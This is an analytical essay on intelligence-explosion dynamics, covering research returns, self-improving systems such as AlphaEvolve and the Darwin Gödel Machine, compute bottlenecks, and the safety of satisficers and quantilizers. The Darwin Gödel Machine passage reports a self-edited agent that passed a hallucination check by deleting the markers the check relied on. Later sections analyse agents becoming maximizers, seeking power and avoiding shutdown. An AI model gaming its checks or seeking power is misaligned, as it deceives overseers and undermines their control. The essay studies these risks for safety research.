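Chess, Felten's example, is the only field below 1. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition more relevant to advanced AI than the other specific fields, but even there the 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. They calculated the last figure, which is the roughest, by dividing a typical 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and they advise readers not to rely on it much.

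Eth and Davidson's best guess of r for AI software in 2025 was between 1 and 4. Efficiency data exclude some improvements made after a model's main training, which they think could raise r by up to a factor of two. Entirely new capabilities might double it again. These adjustments are judgments, and they account for much of the upper part of the range.

A larger uncertainty, in the opposite direction, is how much past progress depended on growing computing power. In the years these data cover, researchers had more computing power every year and could run more and larger experiments. If computing power stopped growing, better software might become much harder to find, so Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of computers. Because this range includes 1, progress could either speed up or slow down. They consider a software-driven explosion reasonably likely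 but say that nobody can be confident either way.

The data also have weaknesses. The number of researchers is a crude measure of research effort, since their average ability may have changed. The image-recognition estimate covers the computing needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing needed to run each one. Even if r is above 1 now, it cannot stay there forever, because it must fall to zero as software approaches physical limits. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect those limits to lie just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research.

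These estimates weaken the search objection but do not refute it. If returns fell as steeply as in Yudkowsky's logarithmic example, r would eventually drop toward zero, and r did not come close to zero in any of these fields during the periods studied.

### The time one cycle takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each such cycle takes the generation time. If this time always exceeds some fixed minimum, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount of capability, so capability cannot become infinite by that date, however large the gains are.

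Ord proves that a vertical asymptote, meaning growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date, requires improvement cycles to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. The gains from each cycle can shrink too, but not so quickly that their total stays below some limit. In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example, AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the cycles instead took 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length would be unlimited and there would be no asymptote.

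Ord thinks there is probably a limit to how short each cycle of improvement can get. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system, and the gains soon run out. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new chipmaking technology can take decades. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about training. If software became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and still make the system ten times larger. They expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

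A minimum cycle time can rule out infinite growth and still allow very fast growth. Suppose each cycle doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. Without a minimum, capability becomes infinite at month 60. If no cycle can take less than a month, capability has doubled 16 times by month 60, a gain of about 65,000 times, and continues to double every month. Ord himself warns that even a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress every year.

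A vast design space could lengthen the cycle by making improvements take longer to find, but part of every cycle goes to training and testing. By Ord's analysis, estimates of r from a limited period can't show whether growth would reach infinity, because that depends on returns at every future level of capability.

### Economists who count abundance as a resource

Some economists regard the vast number of possible ideas as a source of growth. Paul Romer called it "a remarkable blessing" in a 1993 passage that *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) quotes at the start. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible ideas is valuable, a large enough space contains many valuable ones.

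Martin Weitzman, who devised the rule for opening boxes, took up this idea in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In his model, new ideas come from combining old ones, and each new idea can then be used in further combinations. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by the ability to turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones than by the ability to generate new ideas.

Agrawal and colleagues model how well a researcher exploits the combinations. Someone who can draw on n ideas can form Z = 2ⁿ combinations, and the number of discoveries is proportional to

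(Z^θ − 1)/θ.

The parameter θ measures how well the researcher can search among combinations. As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches ln Z, so discoveries rise only in proportion to n, much as they would if the researcher changed one ingredient at a time. With even a small positive θ, discoveries eventually grow exponentially.

| Ideas available | Possible combinations | Discoveries if θ = 0 | Discoveries if θ = 0.1 |
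|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about a million | 14 | 30 |
| 40 | about a trillion | 28 | 150 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 69 | 10,230 |

If θ stays above zero, the growth rate of knowledge eventually rises without limit. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that θ falls to zero as knowledge accumulates, because they expect the complexity of the search to eventually overwhelm any technology. Better AI then speeds up growth for a time but doesn't change its long-run rate. We therefore can't use the model to determine whether a vast space eventually slows progress, because the answer follows from their assumption about θ.

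*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) models each combination of ingredients as a random draw and studies the value of the best one. In an earlier model, steady exponential growth required a heavy-tailed distribution of values. Jones shows that a thin tail is enough if the number of draws grows as fast as the number of combinations. Suppose values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The best of n draws then averages about ln(n) + 0.58, or about 70 for all combinations of 100 ingredients and 139 for 200. Doubling the number of ingredients roughly doubles the value of the best recipe, so if the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage each year, the best recipe improves by about the same percentage.

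This result counts against the claim that progress must stall because good designs are extremely rare, but it depends on searching every combination. Jones notes that even a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. If an agent could test only a million random combinations, the best one it found would be worth about 14, whether it had 100 ingredients or 200. To benefit from the larger space, it would have to test more combinations or predict which ones are good.

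An abundance of possible designs has not been enough for human researchers to speed up growth. Agrawal and colleagues cite figures showing that total factor productivity in the United States, a measure of how efficiently the economy uses labor and capital, grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 but by only 0.40% a year from 2004 to 2014. Growth slowed even though the number of researchers grew exponentially over the long run. The usual explanations are that the easiest ideas have already been found and that researchers must learn more before they can contribute. AI may help more with the second problem than with the first.

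A newer model raises the concern that AI would explore the space too narrowly. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) study companies that choose whether to combine closely related ideas or distant ones. Some automation encourages more distant combinations, but under full automation companies stop attempting them. According to the paper, heavy use of AI might make research less original because AI favors fields with plenty of data and because companies that use similar systems may pursue the same ideas. But the result for full automation follows directly from the paper's formula for AI's power in research. The formula multiplies by the share of tasks left to humans, so when that share is zero, AI's power is zero too, however capable the AI is.

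### Could choice overload slow takeoff?

These authors' objections concern how rare good designs are and how much work it takes to find them. None of them argues that takeoff will be slow because AI systems suffer from choice overload, in which extra options lead to worse choices.

Such an argument could start from the experiments in which language models lose accuracy as lists grow. But an automated researcher can generate a few candidates and test them, so it need not choose from a long list. To stop acceleration, the loss would also have to grow with each improvement in the software. If overload always wasted the same share of research effort, it would slow progress from the start but would not change whether m exceeds b. In most of the experiments, however, stronger models lost accuracy more slowly than weaker ones.

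## Is finding improvements or testing them the tighter limit?

When tests are fast and reliable, as they are for much computer code and for formal proofs, progress depends mostly on the quality of the proposals. Testing is the tighter limit when a test takes weeks of computing or gives an ambiguous result, and more ideas then help little. Better ideas help in both cases, because fewer tests are needed to find one that works.

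### Programs that search for better programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to improve algorithms. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a second program that scores each new version automatically. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly takes an earlier program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and prompts a language model for changes. It runs and scores the changed program and stores the result. The database keeps good programs of several kinds, so one early success doesn't crowd out the alternatives. To save time, AlphaEvolve can run easy tests first and use longer ones only on the programs that pass.

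One change found by AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites this as an example of AI speeding up AI research. Another change recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing power by scheduling jobs better. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, using a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969.

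FunSearch (2023) drew millions of samples from a language model, so each test could take at most about 20 minutes on one processor. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, needed only thousands, and testing each one could take around 100 hours of computing. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) found a new best-known way to pack 26 circles into a square after about 150 candidates. The systems worked on different problems with different models, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of better proposals.

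With a budget of 100,000 computing hours, a system that needs a million candidates to find an improvement can spend six minutes testing each one, while a system that needs a thousand can spend 100 hours. A higher hit rate therefore makes it possible to work on problems where testing each candidate used to take too long.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, is a coding agent that edits itself. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible for a practical coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

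The system starts with one agent and builds an archive of them. At each step, it picks an agent from the archive, favoring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies records of its own performance, proposes a new feature for itself, and rewrites its code. The system then tests the new version on ten programming tasks, and on up to 200 if it looks promising. Any version that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

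After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or about $275 per step. The agent improved through better editing tools and working methods, such as generating several solutions and choosing among them, while the language model inside it stayed the same.

In one comparison run, every new version had to build on the latest one, and the agent improved much less because one bad change affected everything after it. In another, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress also fell short of the main run, which suggests that the main run's better coders were also better at improving code. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that agents can keep getting better even if the process that produces them does not.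 In this case, people set the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents, and kept them the same. The tests were also open to tampering, and one version passed a check for made-up tool use by removing the markers the check relied on.

### How far does random search go?

Any elaborate search method should have to beat random guessing, and for years many barely did. In 2012, James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio studied hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training a model. Developers usually tried every combination on a grid. Nine trials on a three-by-three grid test only three values of each setting, while nine random trials test nine. If only one setting matters, random search tries three times as many values of it. For neural networks with seven settings, Bergstra and Bengio found that eight random trials matched or beat grids averaging 100 trials.

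"Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization" also compared random search with a careful mix of expert judgment and grid search on networks with 32 settings. Random search did equally well on four of seven datasets and better on one.

Architecture search, in which a program designs the structure of a neural network, had a similar history. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed that random search was competitive with leading methods on two standard benchmarks. Kaicheng Yu and colleagues then found that leading methods did about as well, on average, as picking architectures at random from the same space. Antoine Yang and colleagues compared eight methods on five datasets and found that many of the methods struggled to beat the average randomly chosen design.

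Random search did well because researchers had used their knowledge to design the search space, choosing building blocks and a layout that made nearly every design work. Google's AutoML-Zero (2020) removed most of that help by assembling learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Good programs were extremely rare in its search space, and a search that modified its earlier successes beat random search by a wider margin as the tasks got harder.

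### A vast space with a reliable checker

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The result implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The system later strengthened the result twice.

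There are unlimited possible proofs, but Lean checks only the one it receives, so the work depends on that proof and not on how many others exist. Lean can also check proofs too long for a person to read in practice. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an AI proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take about 600 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

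A checker helps most when it can confirm parts of an answer. Feedback after each decision makes even a blind search manageable, as in the earlier task with 12 decisions. Lean can give such feedback after each step of a proof, but it only confirms that the step is valid, not that it leads toward the theorem, so the system still has to choose which intermediate results to aim for.

The conjecture also shows that a good checker is not enough. It had been open since 2008, and Lean had existed for most of that time. It was proved in 2026 because the proposals had improved, so finding the proof was the tighter limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, assumes that OpenAI had tried it before releasing a batch of other proofs in October. He adds in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he doesn't know how much of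 the credit belongs to PSI's system and how much to the model.

Aaronson accepted the proof before he understood it, because Lean had certified it and human experts had reviewed it. He had more reason than most to want such checks, because in 2019 he had written about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

### Which ideas deserve a test?

Most research has no formal checker like Lean. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that self-improving systems rely on, from formal checkers as the strongest to a model's opinion of its own work as the weakest. They find that the strongest demonstrated improvements come from systems with the strongest signals. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. In a study of nine models translating literature, revision improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original.

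Even a perfect test doesn't determine what to test. Chen and colleagues therefore split setting a research direction into two tasks, judging candidates and deciding which questions are worth the effort. Their ranking covers only the judging of candidates.

Researchers disagree about which part is hardest. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Many thought AI lacked creativity or "research taste", roughly the ability to pick experiments worth running. Two thought the difficulty was validation, because AI can easily produce ideas but struggles to tell good ones from bad.

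A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize those few, and models tend to learn what is typical of their data, not what is exceptional. A professor, far more optimistic, described automated research as a huge search through the decisions that affect a model's performance. He saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, given enough computing power. A scientist at a leading company expected models to become able to rank their own answers, after which human time would no longer limit research.

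A researcher's taste can serve as a quick, unreliable test before the slow one. Suppose one idea in 100 is good, and the researcher's taste keeps 80% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 ideas, 107 survive, and eight of those are good. The number of slow tests per success falls from 100 to about 13, but the researcher loses a fifth of the good ideas. An AI system with poor taste would need to run about seven times as many slow tests to match this researcher's output.

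The student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, but the proofs of 2026 count against that, at least in mathematics. Stanford researchers who studied PSI's proof wrote that it brings earlier lines of work together "in a rather magical way". The student also objected that nobody can predict which idea will transform a field. The proofs don't refute this, because mathematicians had already picked out the conjecture as important. The interviews are a poor guide to how common each view is, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and they were not a random sample.

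### Better predictions call for more tests

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models what happens when AI improves the ranking of ideas but testing stays the same. It applies Weitzman's rule for opening boxes to research. A predictive model gives each possible combination of ingredients a probability of success, and an innovator tests the likeliest ones first, stopping when one succeeds or the next is not worth the cost of testing.

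For example, suppose a test costs 2% of the value of a success. With a weak model, no candidate has more than a 1% estimated chance of success, so no test is worthwhile and the project never starts. With a better model, the innovator can identify ten candidates with a 20% chance each. The innovator then has an 89% chance of success and runs 4.5 tests on average, for an expected profit of 80% of the value of a success.

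Better prediction has raised the number of tests from zero to 4.5. If tests had been cheap enough to make the project worthwhile even with the weak model, better prediction would have reduced the number instead. Its effect on total demand for testing therefore depends on how many new projects become worth starting. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that society may miss much of the benefit of AI unless it also invests heavily in testing capacity.

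They also compare testing candidates one after another with testing them all at once. If each test in the example takes a month, testing all ten together takes a month and uses ten tests. Testing in sequence saves more than half of the tests but can take ten months. If each test takes a day, testing in sequence takes ten days at most, so there is little reason to test in parallel. Speeding up tests therefore helps sequential testing more, and a research field can end up running either slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. Governments have begun to fund "self-driving labs", in which an AI proposes an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the result guides the next proposal.

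In the model, a positive test is always right. That is more realistic for a proof checker than for a drug trial or an experiment on a new training method.

### Can research labor replace computing power?

Testing an idea about large AI systems usually means training a model, which takes a lot of computing power. If careful thought can reduce the need for such experiments, a company with millions of automated researchers could progress quickly on the computers it already has. Otherwise, the extra researchers would mostly wait for results.

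Whitfill and Wu express this with a standard formula from economics. Research effort F depends on the computing power available for research, K, and on labor, L:

F = [γKᵖ + (1 − γ)Lᵖ]^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight on computing power, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, a company can make up for scarce computing power with more labor. When σ is below 1, research effort cannot exceed a ceiling set by the computing power. The table shows how research effort changes as labor grows, with computing power fixed and the two inputs weighted equally.

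| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | 10,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 35 times | about 3,200 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | just under 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing, which gave an estimate of 2.58, far above 1. When they instead assumed that the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models is what matters, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

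The two estimates conflict because a unit of computing became much cheaper while a large experiment became more expensive. The leading models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Throughout, companies shifted their spending from wages to computing. If the relevant input is computing, they bought more of it as it became cheaper, which suggests they were substituting it for labor. But if the relevant input is large experiments, companies spent more on them even as their price rose relative to wages, presumably because labor couldn't replace them.

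The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also less secure than it seems, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing another way. They call this qualitatively similar, but the new figure is below 1, the value that separates the two predictions.

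How tightly testing limits progress depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size test, the same computers can run a thousand times as many tests. In their model, a fixed ratio between test size and full size would not change whether growth eventually accelerates, but an AI that kept getting better at learning from small tests would keep loosening the limit.

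Recent evidence from Anthropic shows that models can improve without ever-larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because a company may need many experiments to discover how to train a better model with less computing power.

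Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the company in 2026 and estimated that its models were improving at only about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. Lines of code and model performance are different measures, but the gap suggests that writing code was not the main limit.

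*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing for another year. The increase ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) identifies as most informative, so outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning.

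Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Ten times the labor alone makes progress 3.5 times as fast, while ten times both inputs makes it ten times as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments, so some of the acceleration that seems to come from AI would come from the added computing. The argument rests partly on Anthropic's incentives. If it is right, AI labor and testing capacity have been growing together, and the recent acceleration is a poor guide to what would happen if computing power stopped growing.

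### When small gains lead nowhere

A small improvement is good enough to adopt if it saves at least as much as its tests cost and leaves later options open. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in training time meets both conditions. It saves $1 million on a $100 million training run and doesn't commit anyone to a particular kind of model. But a loop that finds only gains of this size would need 70 of them to double efficiency.

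Small gains are also hard to verify. Suppose the results of a training method vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2%, and a researcher adopts a change if it appears to help by at least 1%. The researcher needs 32 runs each of the old and new versions to reduce the chance of adopting a useless change to 2.3%. For gains a tenth as large, the researcher needs 3,200 runs of each to be as reliable. A 10% gain usually shows up in a single pair of runs.

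Even with 32 runs of each version, the test can be too weak if good changes are rare. Suppose one proposal in 100 brings a true gain of 1% and the rest do nothing. Out of 10,000 proposals, the researcher would adopt about 50 of the 100 good ones and about 225 useless ones, so more than four in five adopted changes would achieve nothing. If half of the proposals were good, about 96% of the changes adopted using the same test would be real gains. When good changes are rarer, the researcher therefore has to run more tests, and each test has to be more reliable.

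Tests on small models can also mislead, because some improvements grow with scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient for a small model and four times as efficient for a large one. A researcher who requires at least a 1.2-times gain on small models would reject it, and might instead adopt a design that helps small models more but doesn't help large ones. Davidson thinks such cases weaken the argument for a software intelligence explosion, but only slightly if companies measure progress the way he expects.

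A search that accepts every small gain can get stuck when the path to a much better design first leads through worse ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this risk by keeping weaker agents in its archive, and the ancestors of its best agent included some that scored lower than their own parents. This takes extra tests, because most weak designs never lead to better ones, so it is more worthwhile when a test takes minutes than when it takes a month of computing.

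Matrix multiplication shows how long a field can keep making small gains from one method. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps. Mathematicians have been trying to find the lowest possible value of ω since the 1960s. By 1990 they had brought it down from 3 to about 2.376. Over the next 34 years, they refined the same basic method and reached 2.371. In 2015, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a broad class of such refinements could never bring ω below about 2.308.

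In October 2026, OpenAI proved that an exponent of 2.25 is possible, which must have taken something outside that class. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI proved that no lower exponent exists. The exponent matters mainly to theorists, because the methods behind the earlier records save time only on impractically large matrices. Still, the second proof makes researchers certain that searching for a lower exponent is pointless, which a long run of small or failed improvements can't do.

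## Are AI designs that settle for good enough safe and useful in vast action spaces?

A design that settles for good enough is safe only if something besides its standard keeps it away from extreme actions. A plain satisficer has no such safeguard, but a quantilizer does, because it chooses among actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might plausibly take. This works well when the trusted source takes useful actions fairly often, but guarantees nothing when useful actions are extremely rare.

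### Why a threshold lets extreme actions through

Suppose an agent has to make at least ten paperclips. Bending wire by hand meets this standard, and so does taking over a steelworks. The standard has no upper limit, so it doesn't separate modest plans from drastic ones, and the agent's behavior depends on how it generates plans. If 1,000 modest plans and a million drastic ones would work, an agent that picks uniformly among them will choose a drastic one 99.9% of the time. An agent that considers plans in the order an office worker would think of them will almost certainly bend the wire.

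A standard that is hard to meet can also make an agent take more risks. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) cites studies showing that animals tend to prefer unpredictable food sources when they expect to get less food than they need. For an AI system, suppose a safe plan always makes eight paperclips, while a gamble makes 20 or none with equal probability. If the standard is an average of at least ten paperclips, only the gamble meets it.

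### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

*Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 essay by Stuart Armstrong, argues that a satisficer able to rewrite its own code has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. The satisficer in the essay aims for a certain expected (average) number of paperclips. If its target is nine, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected number, so becoming one generally doesn't lower that number. If the satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its target, becoming a maximizer would reach it too, and might take less work.

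One of the essay's readers gives an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself to reach its target. The agent's target is an expected nine paperclips, and it goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and it gets ten if it turns those down. A satisficer would accept the nine, so its expected number before the toss is 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for ten, which raises the expected number to 9, so the agent has to become a maximizer before the toss.

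Two changes to the design remove the agent's need to rewrite itself. If the agent chooses a whole plan before the toss, the plan can include turning down the first offer, though the agent then acts just as a maximizer would. If the agent instead places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth, it expects a value of 8.5 either way. But it would still maximize this capped value, so it would keep working to become more certain that it has nine paperclips, for example by counting them repeatedly.

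Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximizers. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that becoming a maximizer is one acceptable plan among many, which the design does not forbid. A rule against it would also have to stop the agent from building a separate maximizer, or a simpler machine that keeps gathering resources after the agent has what it needs. Requiring that the expected number never fall below the target again would not work either, because the agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off. Its expectation cannot fall if it never learns anything new.

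### Does settling remove the incentive to seek power?

Here, an agent has power if it can still bring about many different outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many decision rules favor power, including several that don't maximize. They illustrate this with the game Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple.

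Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the agent, in any of the six possible orders. The table compares a maximizer with a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Maximizer's chance of surviving | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
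| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Both agents survive two-thirds of the time on average, because two of the three outcomes require survival. The same would be true of any rule that always picks an outcome based only on the outcomes' values, because each outcome is equally likely to be picked when we average over every order of the values. If survival opened up 999 outcomes instead of two, both agents would survive 99.9% of the time on average.

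Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, where the larger contains at least n copies of the smaller. A copy is a set that can be turned into the smaller set by swapping outcomes in a way that leaves the full set of choices unchanged. For every way of assigning values to outcomes, at least n times as many rearrangements of those values favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. This holds for agents that maximize, satisfice, pick the best of k random outcomes, or even pick the worst outcome they can.

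The theorem counts rearrangements of values and doesn't estimate which goals developers will give AI systems. It covers quantilizers only when their trusted distribution is uniform, with every outcome equally likely. A distribution based on human behavior can make an outcome unlikely whatever its value, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli say they don't yet see how to apply their results to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe.

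An agent must also be capable enough to reach the extra outcomes. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, never gets out of the first room in Montezuma's Revenge, so changing its rewards can't make it seek what lies beyond that room. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to produce agents that developers can redirect toward more kinds of outcomes, and that therefore have stronger tendencies to seek power.

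Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that these theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is far from disempowering humanity. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that designers will use judgment when choosing an AI system's goals, and that anyone who thinks they will choose badly must argue for that separately.

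These objections are sound if someone presents the theorem as proof of a coming catastrophe. They don't affect the narrower point that lowering an agent's standard doesn't by itself remove its tendency to keep options open. Removing that tendency depends on the agent's goals or on how it selects the actions it considers.

### How a quantilizer limits risk

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Her design uses a trusted distribution, a proxy score for each action, and a fraction q. The trusted distribution gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones, stopping when their probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their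 original probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it comes to pick the highest-scoring action that has any probability under that distribution.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof of the main safety property. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It drops the other actions entirely and may keep only part of the probability of an action at the cutoff. For every action, then,

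Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now suppose each action has a hidden cost C(a) that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D)/q.

For example, if a person would cause a certain disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most one time in 10,000. This holds even if nobody knows which actions lead to the disaster and the score ignores it. The quantilizer reaches this limit if the disastrous actions have the highest scores. No other rule that makes each action at most 100 times as likely as the person does can achieve a higher expected score, because the quantilizer already gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as that cap allows.

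According to MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's work, a quantilizer can also avoid Armstrong's problem. Building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice, but if people hardly ever build one, a quantilizer that imitates them will hardly ever build one either. This argument is weaker for an AI system that does AI research. AI researchers routinely train systems to score as highly as possible, so building a maximizer would be a common action in a distribution based on their work.

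### When useful actions are rare

A smaller q makes a quantilizer more useful but weakens its guarantee. To pick useful actions reliably, it needs a q no larger than the share of trusted actions that are useful. The table shows what this means for a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution.

| Share of trusted actions that are useful | Required q | Upper limit on the chance of disaster |
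|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁶ | no limit |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁻⁹ | no limit |

In the last row, the formula gives an upper limit of 1,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Disastrous actions here are 1,000 times as common as useful ones. If they also score higher, the quantilizer is certain to pick one. If they score no better than ordinary actions, the quantilizer may be perfectly safe, but the guarantee doesn't show that.

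The size of the action space doesn't appear in these limits. The share of useful actions is how often the trusted source produces one, so a quantilizer can write a 1,000-token program with a strong guarantee if that source often writes useful programs of that length. A developer can't avoid the problem by training a model to produce useful actions more often. If training makes some responses up to 1,000 times as likely and the developer then quantilizes with q = 0.1, those responses can be 10,000 times as likely as under the original model.

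The guarantee is also only as reliable as the estimate of the original risk. To be 95% confident that disasters occur less than once in a million samples, a developer would need about three million samples from the trusted source with no disasters, and few human tasks have records that long.

### Ten small steps

Quantilizing each step of a long task separately weakens the guarantee much faster. With q = 0.1, each step can become up to ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten steps can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.

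Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and people take each of them one time in four. People would complete the sequence about one time in a million. But the quantilizer chooses each step from the top-scoring tenth of what people would do. If the harmful steps score highest, they fill that whole tenth, so the quantilizer takes every one of them and is certain to cause the disaster, even though each step is ordinary on its own.

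The guarantee is less fragile when a single step is enough to cause the disaster. If a person's action at each step has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, regardless of earlier steps, quantilizing raises that chance to at most one in 100,000. Over ten steps, the total risk is at most one in 10,000, compared with about one in 100,000 for a person.

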